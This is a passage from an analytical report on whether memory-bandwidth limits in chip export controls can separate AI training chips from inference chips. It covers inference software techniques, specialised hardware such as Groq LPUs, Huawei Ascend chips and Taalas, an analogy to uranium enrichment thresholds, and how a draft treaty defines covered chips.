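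Those who favour controls worry most about automated research. Somala expects research agents to find better ways to build AI, which would make the next agents better researchers. More chips mean more agents and more ideas tested, so a small lead in inference capacity could grow into a decisive one. But Somala also notes that the agents need training chips for their experiments, so a country with only inference chips could run short of capacity for experiments before it runs short of agents.

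A limit on chip sales can therefore greatly affect what a state does with AI while barely affecting what a small group does. If controls removed 99,000 of the 100,000 H20s, the remaining 1,000 could still run about 22,000 agents with short contexts. That is very few for an economy the size of China's, but far more than a criminal group would need.

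## Software and chip designs that get around a bandwidth limit

An export limit in GB/s restricts how fast a chip can read its memory, but not how much it must read for each token. Developers have cut that amount severalfold. Companies can also assign different parts of the work to different chips, or buy chips that use almost no DRAM.

### Fewer bytes for each token

During decode, a chip reads the model's weights and the KV cache. Software can shrink either one or use a single read for several tokens.

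| Method | Example | What shrinks | Factor | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit weights instead of 16-bit | Llama 3 70B | Weights | Almost 4 | Some accuracy |
| Grouped-query attention | Llama 3 70B | Cache | 8 | Slightly weaker attention |
| Multi-head latent attention | DeepSeek-V3 | Cache | 57 | Much more arithmetic |
| Sparse attention | DeepSeek-V3.2 at 100,000 tokens | Cache reads | A further 4 | The model may skip text it needs |
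| Speculative decoding | Three drafted tokens, 80% accepted | Weight and cache reads | Almost 3 | Wasted arithmetic |

The simplest way around a bandwidth limit is to store each weight in fewer bits. In TrendForce's example, a model with 70 billion weights takes up 140 GB at 16 bits and 35 GB in FP4, a less precise 4-bit format. The real saving is a little less than fourfold, because 4-bit formats also store a shared scale for each small block of weights. Developers often keep sensitive layers at higher precision, which reduces the saving further. Nvidia vice president Ian Buck told reporters in March 2026 that the company's optimised models mix 16-, 8- and 4-bit arithmetic, according to a transcript in Tom's Hardware's *GTC 2026* (2026).

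The cache depends on how the model's attention works. In the original design, each of attention's parallel heads keeps its own numbers for every earlier token. Grouped-query attention lets several heads share one set. Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *MegaScale-Infer*, call it the most popular method and use a formula for memory that amounts to

cache bytes per token = 4 × h × L ÷ g

at 16 bits, where h is the width of the model, L the number of layers and g the number of heads that share a set. For Llama 3 70B, with a width of 8,192, 80 layers and groups of eight, this gives the 328 kB used in earlier sections. Without sharing it would be 2.6 MB. A developer has to choose this design before training, or retrain the model to some extent afterwards.

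DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention compresses the cache much further. DeepSeek-V3 has 128 heads of 128 numbers each, so an ordinary cache would hold 2 × 128 × 128 = 32,768 numbers per token in each layer. The model instead stores 576, which all the heads share. This method requires the heavy arithmetic described earlier, so it is compute-bound on an H20 and much better suited to a chip with slow memory and fast arithmetic.

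Sparse attention reads only part of the cache. In DeepSeek-V3.2, each layer keeps an extra 128 numbers for every earlier token. A quick scoring step reads all of these and picks the 2,048 tokens that seem most relevant, and the main attention then reads only those. With 100,000 tokens of context and one byte per number, each layer reads

100,000 × 128 + 2,048 × 576 ≈ 14 MB

instead of 57.6 MB. The scoring step accounts for over nine-tenths of the 14 MB, so even an extremely long context would not save more than a factor of 4.5. The extra numbers also make the cache 22% bigger, so the chip needs less bandwidth but more capacity.

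Speculative decoding uses a small helper model to draft the next few tokens. The main model checks the whole draft in one pass, much as it would read a short prompt. It keeps the tokens before the first one it rejects and adds one of its own, so the quality of the text doesn't suffer. If the main model accepts each drafted token with probability a, a draft of k tokens yields on average

(1 − a^(k+1)) ÷ (1 − a)

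tokens per pass. With three drafted tokens and an acceptance rate of 80%, that is 2.95.

Mixture-of-experts models benefit less from speculative decoding when they serve a single user. If tokens choose their experts independently, DeepSeek-V3 must read 3.8 times as much expert data to check four tokens as to write one. That more than cancels the saving on the expert layers, though the other layers still benefit.

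### Two methods combined

Suppose an operator runs the 70-billion-weight model with 4-bit weights and a context of 8,000 tokens. A helper with one billion weights, also at 4 bits, drafts three tokens at a time, and the main model accepts 80% of them. In each round, the chip reads the main model, the cache and, three times over, the helper:

35 + 2.6 + 1.5 = 39.1 GB

That produces 2.95 tokens, so each one requires about 13 GB of memory traffic. With one-byte weights and no helper, each token requires 72.6 GB, or 5.5 times as much.

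The table applies the same assumptions to an H20, with 4.0 TB/s of bandwidth, and an RTX PRO 5500, with 1.4 TB/s. It uses the decode formula from the section on rooflines and assumes that the PRO 5500 does 300 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, twice as many as the H20.

| Conversations per chip | Method | H20, tokens per second per user | PRO 5500, tokens per second per user |
|---|---|---|---|
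| 1 | 8-bit weights | 55 | 19 |
| 1 | 4-bit weights | 106 | 37 |
| 1 | 4-bit weights and drafting | 302 | 105 |
| 16 | 4-bit weights | 39 | 18 |
| 16 | 4-bit weights and drafting | 41 | 48 |

With one conversation, the PRO 5500 with the new methods is faster than an H20 without them. An H20 with the same methods is still 2.9 times as fast as the PRO 5500, which is the ratio of their bandwidths. With 16 conversations, the PRO 5500 is faster even when both chips use the methods, because the H20 has hardly any arithmetic capacity left for checking drafts, as Ant Group's engineers also found.

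These are theoretical ceilings, and actual performance depends heavily on the acceptance rate. A helper can often guess the next token in routine code, but less often in an unusual argument, and a helper that guesses poorly can slow generation down.

Software for existing chips is still improving quickly. Buck said that between October and January, Nvidia's engineers used about 1.2 million GPU-hours to make DeepSeek and similar models run four times as fast on the same chips. A fixed limit in GB/s therefore allows more decoding over time. To hold a rival's capacity steady, officials would have to keep lowering the limit.

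### Prefill on one chip and decode on another

An operator can also use separate chips for prefill and decode, so that no one chip has to be good at both. The prefill chip processes the prompt and sends the KV cache to the decode chip, which generates the answer. Both chips need a copy of the weights.

The transfer is usually cheap. With the 70-billion-weight model, a 10,000-token prompt produces 3.3 GB of cache, which takes about 0.07 seconds to send over a 50 GB/s network. Under the simple assumptions used earlier, a 300-token answer then takes:

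| Prefill | Decode | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| H20 | H20 | 14.7 seconds |
| PRO 5500 | H20 | 10.0 seconds |
| H100 | H100 | 7.7 seconds |
| H100 | H20 | 6.7 seconds |

The PRO 5500 stays under the April 2025 bandwidth limit, and Chinese companies already own about a million H20s. Together, the two chips would be much better than H20s alone at answering long prompts. They can also work on different requests at the same time, so a new answer could finish every 5.2 seconds.

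The operator has to divide capacity between prefill and decode to match the workload. If users switch from long documents to long answers, the prefill chips sit idle and the decode chips become overloaded. Using the same kind of chip for both jobs makes it easier to move capacity between them.

### Attention on one chip and experts on another

Researchers at ByteDance and Peking University went further with MegaScale-Infer, splitting decode itself into attention and expert layers. Attention needs memory bandwidth and capacity for its caches, while the expert layers use a chip's arithmetic units efficiently only in very large batches.

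Zhu and colleagues illustrate the problem with Mixtral 8x22B, a model that sends each token to two of eight experts. An A100 needs 156 tokens per expert to use its full arithmetic capacity. A batch of 156 tokens gives each expert only 39, so the expert layers use at most 25% of that capacity. If four groups of attention chips, each with a batch of 156, send their tokens to the same expert chips, every expert gets 156.

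Tokens must then travel between the chips twice in every expert layer. To hide the delay, MegaScale-Infer splits each batch into parts, so the attention chips can process one part while the expert chips process another. Using two parts instead of one raised throughput by a factor of 1.9. Adding a third part hid the time data spent on the network and raised throughput by another 10–38%. The researchers also wrote their own communication software, which cut the typical delay for a 256 kB message by 68% compared with Nvidia's standard library.

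For the mixed version, they used H20s for attention and the L40S, a data-centre card with GDDR memory, for the experts. They chose the pair from a comparison of prices, expressed as multiples of the price of Nvidia's L20 card:

| Chip | Relative price | GB/s per unit of price | Trillion 16-bit operations per second per unit of price |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 1.85 | 2,214 | 80 |
| L40S | 1.08 | 800 | 335 |
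| H800 | 5.28 | 650 | 187 |

The H800 provides less bandwidth per dollar than the H20 and less arithmetic per dollar than the L40S. A company that can efficiently divide work between those two types of chip has less need for an expensive chip that is good at both.

On the mixed cluster, MegaScale-Infer produced up to 1.86 times as many tokens for the same money as TensorRT-LLM, Nvidia's serving software, did on H20s alone. The paper's introduction gives 1.7 times. It is hard to tell how much of this came from mixing chips, since dividing the work among identical A100-generation chips had already raised throughput by 1.28 to 1.90 times. The test also allowed 150 milliseconds per token, or less than seven tokens per second for each user, which is too slow for most reasoning models. The typical conversation in the test was under 1,000 tokens long.

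StepFun's cheapest arrangement, with H20s for attention and H800s for the rest, follows the same principle. Nvidia adopted a different version in 2026, pairing its Rubin GPUs with racks of Groq 3 LPUs. The Rubin chips handle prefill, attention and the KV cache, while the LPUs hold the expert weights in SRAM and process the expert layers. According to daily.dev's summary of Nvidia's technical description, the LPUs can also draft tokens for speculative decoding.

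ByteDance's system runs the expert layers on the chip with cheap arithmetic, while Nvidia's runs them on the chip with the fastest memory, because the two use different batch sizes. ByteDance gathers large batches to reduce costs, so its expert layers mainly need arithmetic. Nvidia uses smaller batches to produce very fast replies, so its system spends more time reading weights for each token.

Buck's target is 1,000 tokens per second for agents that use models with one or two trillion weights and contexts of 400,000 to 500,000 tokens. In Tom's Hardware's transcript, Buck claims that one Rubin rack and two LPU racks can match dozens of LPU racks without Rubin. Buck also said that the LPUs add no value for ordinary chatbots, recommendation systems or work that can wait.

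In August 2026, NVIDIA announced that the LPU racks were in full production and that the cloud company Nebius would be the first to adopt them. In a test by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, the system generated 3,400 tokens per second with 100,000 tokens of context, four times as fast as the nearest alternative. The test used Gemma 4 31B, which is small enough to fit in the SRAM of one rack, so the result is weak evidence of how fast the system would run trillion-weight models.

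### Rubin CPX, a prefill chip that Nvidia shelved

Nvidia announced the Rubin CPX, its chip for prefill, in September 2025 and expected to release it at the end of 2026. IT-Online reports that the chip would perform up to 30,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second and have 128 GB of GDDR7 memory. In *Rubin CPX*, Lockwood puts its arithmetic speed 20% above that of the standard Rubin chip. He assumes that the advertised speed includes sparsity, in which case the dense speed would be 15,000 trillion operations per second.

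GDDR7 would have made the CPX cheaper without slowing prefill much. The large multiplications in training do at least as much arithmetic per byte as prefill, so slow memory would not have prevented the chip from doing those either. Under a rule based only on memory bandwidth, the CPX would have counted as a weak chip.

Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia removes Rubin CPX accelerators from its roadmap* (2026) reports that the CPX was missing from Nvidia's roadmap in March 2026. Buck confirmed that Nvidia had pulled it to concentrate on the LPU, but called the CPX "still a good idea". The reasoning was that a prefill chip only shortens the wait for the first token, which customers can already do by adding ordinary GPUs, while a faster decode chip speeds up every token after the first.

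Reports since then disagree. Zuhair, in *NVIDIA’s Rubin CPX Is Off the Roadmap*, wrote that the chip might return with Feynman, a generation due in 2028. Schilling, in *Mit HBM4 anstatt GDDR7*, reported a release in early 2027 with HBM4 in place of the GDDR7 that made the CPX unusual. HardverFokusz.hu's *NVIDIA Rubin HPC GPU* (2026) then reported in November that Nvidia had confirmed the cancellation at a supercomputing conference. HardverFokusz.hu is a small Hungarian news site, but its account fits what Buck said in March. The GDDR7 version, at least, is very unlikely to appear.

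### Huawei's Ascend 950PR and 950DT

Huawei is selling a prefill chip, one of two versions of its Ascend 950. Epoch AI notes that both versions use the same processor die, and Tom's Hardware finds that they differ only in their memory and launch dates.

| | Ascend 950PR | Ascend 950DT |
|---|---|---|
| Intended work | Prefill and recommendation | Decode and training |
| 8-bit arithmetic, trillion operations per second | 1,000 | 1,000 |
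| 4-bit arithmetic, trillion operations per second | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Link speed | 2 TB/s | 2 TB/s |
| Announced memory | 128 GB | 144 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 1.6 TB/s | 4.0 TB/s |
| Ridge point at 8 bits | 625 | 250 |
| Planned launch | First quarter of 2026 | Fourth quarter of 2026 |

Huawei has used these labels since it presented the chips in 2025, according to Forrester's *Huawei Connect 2025*. It assigns both decode and training to the chip with fast memory, and prefill, which is also inference, to the chip with slow memory. The labels therefore don't support the idea that fast memory marks out an inference chip. A government that allowed the 950DT because its bandwidth suits decode would be allowing the chip that Huawei recommends for training.

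Huawei's 950DT and the H20 both have 4.0 TB/s of memory bandwidth, but the 950DT does 3.4 times as much 8-bit arithmetic. The 950PR, rather than the 950DT, has a ratio of arithmetic to bandwidth like that of an H100, whose ridge point is 591 at 8 bits.

TrendForce says Huawei made this choice because decode and training both need more memory bandwidth and faster links. The links can't be the reason, because both chips have the same ones. Memory capacity is also a doubtful reason. Huawei's specifications for its Atlas 950 SuperPoD list 96 GB for each 950DT, a third less than the company had announced, while Tom's Hardware reports 112 GB for the Atlas 350, a card with the 950PR.

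The remaining difference between Huawei's 950PR and 950DT is bandwidth. More bandwidth helps with the memory-bound parts of training, and especially with reinforcement learning, but it matters much less for the large matrix multiplications in pre-training. The 950PR should be able to do those almost as fast as the 950DT, so Huawei's labels probably reflect the uses it expects customers to buy each chip for as much as what the chips can do.

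The products listed so far are also somewhat slower than Huawei promised. A SuperPoD cabinet with 64 chips does 58,800 trillion 8-bit operations per second, or 919 trillion per chip. The Atlas 350 does 1,560 trillion 4-bit operations per second, 22% less than Huawei promised for the 950PR. Huawei claims this is 2.87 times the H20's speed, but the H20 has no 4-bit arithmetic, so the comparison is between different kinds of calculation.

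Wccftech reports that Huawei planned to make 750,000 950PRs in 2026, and that ByteDance and Alibaba intended to order them. At the announced specifications, that many chips would have as much memory bandwidth as 300,000 H20s but as much 8-bit arithmetic throughput as 2.5 million. Chinese companies could use the Huawei chips for prefill and the H20s they already own for decode. American limits on the bandwidth of Nvidia's chips would not affect the Huawei chips.

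### Chips that keep the weights in SRAM

SRAM makes it possible to read weights extremely fast without any DRAM bandwidth. Dividing capacity by bandwidth gives the time a chip needs to read everything it holds:

| Chip | Memory | Capacity | Bandwidth | Time to read all of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | HBM | 96 GB | 4.0 TB/s | 24 milliseconds |
| Nvidia Rubin | HBM4 | 288 GB | 22 TB/s | 13 milliseconds |
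| Groq 3 LPU | SRAM | 0.5 GB | 150 TB/s | 0.003 milliseconds |

The Rubin figures come from 3DTested. *NVIDIA Unveils Vera Rubin With Groq's LPX to Break Into Inference* (Zuhair, 2026) lists the Groq 3 at 1,200 trillion 8-bit operations per second, four times the H20's speed. The Groq 3's ridge point for SRAM is therefore only 8 operations per byte, so even a small batch keeps its arithmetic units busy.

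The drawback is limited memory capacity. A model with a trillion one-byte weights would need 2,000 of these chips, or about eight racks, for the weights alone, and more for the KV cache. Storing the weights at 4 bits would still take four racks, and the current LPU doesn't calculate at 4 bits. Buck's combination of two LPU racks and one Rubin rack has only 256 GB of SRAM, so it must either run a smaller model or keep some of the weights elsewhere.

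Nvidia states that each LPU rack has 12 TB of ordinary DDR5 memory in addition to its SRAM. The LPU's total DRAM bandwidth under the American rules may therefore be above zero, unless Nvidia counts traffic to this memory as interconnect bandwidth. Either way, the figure would leave out nearly all of the memory speed that makes the chip useful.

Capacity also makes the LPU a poor training chip. A rack does about as much 8-bit arithmetic as 155 H100s. But to train even an 8-billion-weight model with Adam and four-byte numbers, it would have to store the weights, gradients and two running averages:

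8 billion × 4 × 4 bytes = 128 GB

That would fill the rack's SRAM completely, with no room for the intermediate results of the forward pass.

Nvidia licensed the LPU's design from the start-up Groq in December 2025 in a non-exclusive deal, according to CRN's *Nvidia Puts Groq LPU, Vera CPU And Bluefield-4 DPU* (2026). Groq can therefore license the design to others too.

Cerebras, another American company, uses SRAM on a much larger scale. *Cerebras Inference* (Willison, 2024) describes its WSE-3 as a single chip with 57 times the area of an H100, 900,000 cores and 44 GB of on-chip memory. When Cerebras launched its online service in August 2024, the service generated 1,800 tokens per second with Llama 3.1 8B and 450 with the 70-billion-weight version. At 16 bits per weight, the smaller model fits on one WSE-3 and the larger needs four.

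Cerebras also sells its machines for training. The Emirati company G42 and its partners used them in 2023 to train Jais, an Arabic and English language model. During training, external memory holds the weights, and the machine streams them to the chip one layer at a time. A large SRAM chip with no DRAM of its own can thus be used for both training and fast inference.

### Chips with one model fixed in the circuit

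The Toronto start-up Taalas builds the weights of Llama 3.1 8B into the transistors of its HC1 chip, so they never travel from a separate memory to the processor (SiliconANGLE, *AMD acquires Taalas to hardwire AI models into silicon*, 2026).

The HC1 generates about 17,000 tokens per second for one user running Llama 3.1 8B. The Kaitchup's *Taalas HC1* puts Cerebras at about 2,000 and Groq at about 600 with the same model. CNX Software's *Taalas HC1 hardwired Llama-3.1 8B AI accelerator* (2026) reports that the HC1 costs a twentieth as much to build as the Cerebras chip and uses a tenth of the power.

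Some of the speed comes from low precision. Willison (2026), in *Taalas serves Llama 3.1 8B at 17,000 tokens/second*, notes that Taalas stores the weights at 3 and 6 bits, so the whole model takes up between 3 and 6 GB. To match the HC1 without drafting, an ordinary chip would have to read its memory at

3 to 6 GB × 17,000 per second = 51 to 102 TB/s,

or at least 12 times the speed of an H20.

An HC1 can't be used to train a new model because its main weights are fixed. Owners can adjust its behaviour with low-rank adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that they train on another chip and load alongside the fixed ones. They could use the HC1 to generate rollouts for training such an adapter, or to generate synthetic text. A thousand HC1s would produce a trillion tokens in about 16 hours, though text from an 8-billion-weight model from 2024 has limited use for training a better one.

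The main commercial problem is that models go out of date. Llama 3.1 8B was 19 months old when Taalas announced the HC1 in February 2026. Futurum's *AMD Acquires Taalas to Advance AI Workload Optimization* (2026) puts the company's design cycle, from finished model to silicon, at two months. A cycle that short would reduce the delay, but customers would still have to buy new chips for every new model. Large models are another obstacle. The heise online article *AI inference cast in silicon* reports that the HC1 needs around 53 billion transistors for a small model, and calls the chip a technology demonstrator.

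AMD (2026) announced in August that it had agreed to buy Taalas, subject to regulatory approval, and would combine Taalas's technology with its own GPUs. AMD hasn't described the combined system. One possible use is speculative decoding, in which a small fixed model drafts tokens for a large one on a GPU. The GPU would still need DRAM but would read the large model's weights less often.

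## Candidate limits tested on real chips

A memory bandwidth limit would have to separate training chips from inference chips, much as enrichment levels separate weapons uranium from civilian uranium. Natural uranium contains 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope (a variant of the element) that can sustain a chain reaction. Most power reactors need 3–5%, and bomb designers prefer more than 90%. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) puts the boundary between low-enriched and highly enriched uranium at 20%.

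### What supports the 20% line

The main physical reason for the line is critical mass, the amount of material that a chain reaction needs to keep going. Less enriched uranium needs more of it. Brown and Glaser, in *On the Origins and Significance of the Limit Demarcating Low-Enriched Uranium*, trace the line to a 1954 memorandum by Lawrence Hafstad of the US Atomic Energy Commission. Hafstad estimated the least uranium that could produce an explosion equal to 1,000 tons of TNT:

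kilograms of uranium = 2 ÷ C^1.7

Here C is the fraction of uranium-235. The formula gives about 2 kg for fully enriched uranium, 31 kg at 20% and 100 kg at 10%. Hafstad thought the formula unreliable at low enrichment and considered 10% uranium safe in any quantity. Below about 5%, no amount would explode.

The other reason is that enrichment gets easier as it goes on. Holdren, in *On Enriched Uranium and (Iranian) Nuclear Bombs*, calculates that a country with 5% enriched reactor fuel has already done 71% of the work needed to reach 93%. At 20% enrichment, it has done about 90% of the work, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Uranium Enrichment* (2021).

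The critical mass and the effort both change gradually around 20%. By Hafstad's formula, a bomb takes 34 kg of uranium at 19% and 28 kg at 21%. Brown and Glaser conclude that officials settled on 20% largely because research reactors would run almost as well on it as on weapon-grade fuel. Hafstad offset that concession by limiting the quantity, so that no country could collect enough 20% uranium for one bomb. The United States soon dropped the quantity limit and later forgot it. The IAEA still uses quantities to plan inspections, which the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* lists as 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium and 75 kg in low-enriched uranium.

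Physicists still argue about the 20% enrichment limit. Many new reactor designs use fuel at 19.75%, just under the limit, much as Nvidia set the RTX PRO 5500's bandwidth at 1,398 GB/s. Kemp, Lyman and colleagues (2024) calculated that a few hundred to 1,000 kg of such fuel could produce an explosion as large as the one at Hiroshima, and proposed a limit of 10–12%. Cosgrove and Read (2024), in *On the practicalities of producing a nuclear weapon using high-assay low-enriched uranium*, replied that the formula behind this result doesn't suit weakly enriched uranium, where the chain reaction grows so slowly that the core may expand again before much energy is released. They added that a 12% limit would rule out uranium fuel for a whole family of reactors. Both sides are weighing the risk of weapons against the burden on reactors, as Hafstad did.

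The uranium line suggests four tests for a limit on chips:

- Is there a physical reason for it? Below about 5% enrichment, a bomb is impossible whatever the design.
- Is there a gap between the two classes? Power-reactor fuel and bomb material are far apart, although research reactors and the newer fuels fill some of the space.
- Can a buyer combine permitted items into a forbidden one? Two loads of 5% fuel only make a bigger load of 5% fuel. Going further takes centrifuges.
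- Does the number stay valid? Uranium-235 behaves as it did in 1954, though Kemp and colleagues point out that tools for designing bombs have spread.

Memory bandwidth passes the physical test, since it really does limit decode. The other tests depend on the chips that companies make.

### Twelve chips compared

The table uses dense 8-bit arithmetic speeds because makers publish them for nearly all of these chips. The speeds of the B300 and MI455X come from StorageReview's *AMD MI455X and Helios*. For Rubin, Nvidia now lists 19.2 TB/s of bandwidth, less than the 22 TB/s in StorageReview's comparison. The Rubin CPX, which Nvidia dropped, would have had 2 TB/s, according to SemiAnalysis' *Another Giant Leap*. Its arithmetic speed is an estimate that assumes the advertised 4-bit speed includes sparsity and that the chip would run half as fast at 8 bits.

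Testing a limit requires defining which chips it should cover. Here, a chip counts as good for training if it performs at least 900 trillion operations per second, a little under half the H100's speed, and as good for decode if it reads its memory at 3 TB/s or more. The Groq 3 meets the arithmetic threshold but has too little memory for training.

| Chip | Memory | 8-bit arithmetic, trillion operations per second | Bandwidth, TB/s | Ridge point, operations per byte | Good for |
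|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI455X | HBM | 20,130 | 23.3 | 864 | Both |
| Rubin | HBM | 17,500 | 19.2 | 911 | Both |
| Rubin CPX | GDDR | About 7,500 | 2.0 | About 3,750 | Training |
| B300 | HBM | 5,000 | 8.0 | 625 | Both |
| H200 | HBM | 1,979 | 4.8 | 412 | Both |
| H100 | HBM | 1,979 | 3.35 | 591 | Both |
| Groq 3 LPU | SRAM | 1,200 | 150 | 8 | Decode |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM | 1,000 | 4.0 | 250 | Both |
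| Ascend 950PR | HBM | 1,000 | 1.6 | 625 | Training |
| RTX 5090 | GDDR | 838 | 1.79 | 468 | Neither |
| RTX PRO 5500 | GDDR | Probably just under 600 | 1.40 | About 430 | Neither |
| H20 | HBM | 296 | 4.0 | 74 | Decode |

These classes are rough. An H20 can train a model slowly, and Chinese companies want the PRO 5500 for inference even though it is classed here as good for neither training nor inference. The arithmetic limit also falls between two chips with similar values, the RTX 5090 at 838 and the Ascend 950 at 1,000.

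Half of the chips are good for both training and inference, so no gap separates a training class from an inference class. Excluding the cancelled CPX and the SRAM-based Groq 3, the three chips with the most compute also have the most memory bandwidth, in the same order. This makes commercial sense because a company that spends tens of thousands of dollars on a chip wants to use it for both.

The next table applies five limits to the twelve chips, once for a government that wants to control training and once for a government that wants to control decode. Bandwidth here means DRAM bandwidth, as it does in American law.

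| Limit | Training: wrongly permitted | Training: wrongly caught | Decode: wrongly permitted | Decode: wrongly caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bandwidth above 3 TB/s | Ascend 950PR, Rubin CPX | H20 | Groq 3 | None |
| Ratio of bandwidth to arithmetic, with the line at 150 operations per byte | None | RTX 5090, PRO 5500, Groq 3 | H100, H200, B300, Rubin, MI455X, Ascend 950DT, Groq 3 | None |
| Bandwidth above 3 TB/s or arithmetic above 900 trillion | None | H20, Groq 3 | None | Ascend 950PR, Rubin CPX |
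| Any HBM | Rubin CPX | H20 | Groq 3 | Ascend 950PR |
| National quota on total bandwidth | Rubin CPX, which hardly counts | H20, which counts for more than an H100 | Groq 3 | None |

### A cap on each chip's bandwidth

A memory bandwidth cap of 3 TB/s works well for a government worried about decode, though this result is partly circular because the table uses the same number to define a good decode chip. The cap misclassifies only the Groq 3, because the chip's SRAM doesn't count toward the limit.

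No bandwidth cap works for a government worried about training. To exempt the H20, it would have to raise the cap to at least 4.0 TB/s, which would also exempt the H100. To restrict the Ascend 950PR, it would have to lower the cap below 1.6 TB/s, which would also restrict the RTX 5090, a gaming card.

The Trump administration declined to allow sales to China of Nvidia's B30A, a cut-down Blackwell chip. According to McGuire, the H200 has 20% more memory bandwidth than the B30A, which implies about 4.0 TB/s for the B30A. The H20 has the same bandwidth, but the B30A has more arithmetic performance than even the H200. A bandwidth cap therefore couldn't block the B30A without also blocking the H20.

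A government could instead exempt chips with fast memory on the theory that they are inference chips. That would be much worse than capping bandwidth, since the MI455X and Rubin would be the first to qualify. A high bandwidth cap would at least catch the right chips, but for training it is mostly a less accurate version of an arithmetic cap. A 6 TB/s cap would catch the B300, Rubin and MI455X, while an arithmetic cap of 4,000 trillion operations per second would catch those three and the Rubin CPX.

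### A cap on the ratio of bandwidth to arithmetic

The ratio of bandwidth to compute comes closest to the original idea of a dividing line, because it measures what a chip is specialised for. It is the inverse of the ridge point, so a chip with a high ratio has a low ridge point. The line could go in the gap between the H20, which has a ridge point of 74, and the next DRAM-based chip, the Ascend 950DT, which has one of 250.

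A government worried about decode would control chips with ridge points below 150. Of the twelve chips, this rule would cover only the H20. Every chip that is better at decode would be exempt because its arithmetic throughput is also high. Nvidia could get the H20 exempted by slightly more than doubling its arithmetic throughput, so the rule would reward the company for making a more powerful chip.

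The reverse rule, for training, would control chips with ridge points above 150. It catches every training chip in the table, but also both graphics cards and, if only DRAM counts, the Groq 3. The ratio doesn't depend on size, so a small card can have the same ratio as a data-centre chip.

The reverse rule would also be easy to design around. An H100 processor would not be controlled if it had 13.2 TB/s of memory bandwidth, which would take seven of the MI455X's HBM stacks. The resulting chip would train at least as well as an H100 and run small-batch decode about four times as fast.

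How chips rank also depends on the number format. At 16 bits the ridge points are 295 for the H100 and 208 for Rubin, so Rubin looks more like an inference chip than the H100 does. At 8 bits the order reverses, because Nvidia has improved lower-precision arithmetic much faster than 16-bit arithmetic. A rule would have to specify one format, and chip designers could then shift their effort to another.

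### Separate caps on bandwidth and arithmetic

A rule that controls any chip with either a fast processor or fast memory exempts only the two graphics cards. It covers every chip that is good for training or decode, and chipmakers can't avoid it by trading processor speed for memory speed or the reverse. It even covers the Groq 3, because that chip's arithmetic is fast enough.

This is roughly how American licensing has worked since April 2025, though with lower limits that also cover the RTX 5090. The approach suits a government that wants to limit a rival's total computing power, but it does not separate training from inference. It controls both the H20 and the Rubin CPX, the two most specialised Nvidia GPUs in the table.

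A company can still get around the two limits by combining cards that are just under both. About three PRO 5500s, for example, match an H20's bandwidth.

### A ban on chips with HBM

Among the twelve chips, the presence of HBM separates training chips from inference chips about as well as a bandwidth cap does. HBM is also easy for an inspector to identify without running a speed test.

A limit based on memory type is imprecise because each type covers a wide range of speeds. Nvidia's 2017 V100 uses the older HBM2, as CSIS notes. It reads its memory at 0.9 TB/s, and a ban on HBM would block it but allow the RTX 5090, a gaming card with twice the bandwidth. GDDR has also caught up with earlier HBM. The Rubin CPX's 2 TB/s of GDDR bandwidth would have matched the later version of the A100, the chip on which the United States based its first controls in 2022.

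A ban would push designers further towards GDDR, which costs less than half as much per gigabyte, by SemiAnalysis' estimate for the CPX. Something similar happened after the April 2025 limits. Within weeks, TrendForce's *NVIDIA Is Expected to Launch Special Version of RTX PRO 6000* (2025) forecast demand for 300,000 to 400,000 units of a GDDR7 card for China.

### A cap on total bandwidth or HBM output

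A quota on a country's total bandwidth directly addresses the problem of people combining slow cards, because three slow cards use up as much of the quota as one fast chip. It is the equivalent of Hafstad's forgotten limit on the quantity of uranium.

It would restrict decode fairly well, apart from SRAM chips and better software. For training it would have a perverse effect. Suppose a country may own chips with a total of one million TB/s:

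| Chip | Number allowed | Total 8-bit arithmetic, million trillion operations per second |
|---|---|---|
| H20 | 250,000 | 74 |
| H100 | 299,000 | 591 |
| Rubin | 52,000 | 911 |

Any buyer who wanted to train models would choose Rubin and get 12 times the arithmetic of H20s. The quota would therefore favour the chips that a government worried about training most wants to control.

Counting every chip in a country would also be hard, so officials might prefer to limit the supply of HBM. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make it in large quantities. Rubin's HBM4 may have only two large suppliers, since SemiAnalysis considers Micron effectively out of the running. HBM accounts for about half the manufacturing cost of an Nvidia AI chip, according to an estimate that CSIS cites, so sellers and buyers have good reason to keep careful records.

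McGuire assumes that Nvidia makes 6.75 million AI chips in 2026, which gives a rough estimate of supply. If each chip has 288 GB of HBM, like the B300 and Rubin, they contain about 1.9 billion GB in total. If a fifth are Rubins and the rest have the B300's bandwidth, their combined bandwidth is 69 million TB/s. The million or so H20s in China in 2025 had 4 million TB/s. A worldwide cap on HBM would therefore mainly affect American companies and their customers and would need American support, whereas controls on exports to China are much more limited.

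Those controls seem to have worked at first. McGuire cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that Huawei could have had 1.5 million processor dies made for 2025 but finished only 200,000 to 300,000 chips because it didn't have enough HBM. Huawei's 910C uses two dies, so 1.5 million dies would have been enough for 750,000 chips.

China is trying to make its own HBM. Huawei has announced HBM of its own design for the Ascend 950, and it reportedly plans 750,000 units of the 950PR for 2026, which would need 96 million GB, about 5% of the estimate for Nvidia. How much HBM Chinese factories can make is uncertain, and the 950PR's memory is slow by current standards. Still, a cap that relies on three foreign companies will weaken as Chinese production grows, unless China agrees to it.

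An HBM cap would also have to limit bandwidth rather than the number of stacks, because an MI455X stack supplies almost three times as much bandwidth as an H100 stack.

### How draft treaties define covered chips

The most detailed draft treaty on AI chips doesn't use memory bandwidth. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, MIRI researchers Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose that the United States and China lead a halt to the development of AI far beyond human ability. They write that no "bright line" separates AI chips from other advanced chips, so their draft regulates groups of chips by size. Any cluster with more computing power or more memory than 16 H100s (a combined TPP of 253,184 or 1,280 GB of memory) would have to be in a monitored facility.

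Scher and colleagues chose operations per second as the main measure because they consider it the most relevant to AI training, ahead of properties such as high-bandwidth memory. The definition includes bandwidth only for the network, counting machines in different places as one cluster if the connections between them exceed 25 gigabits per second.

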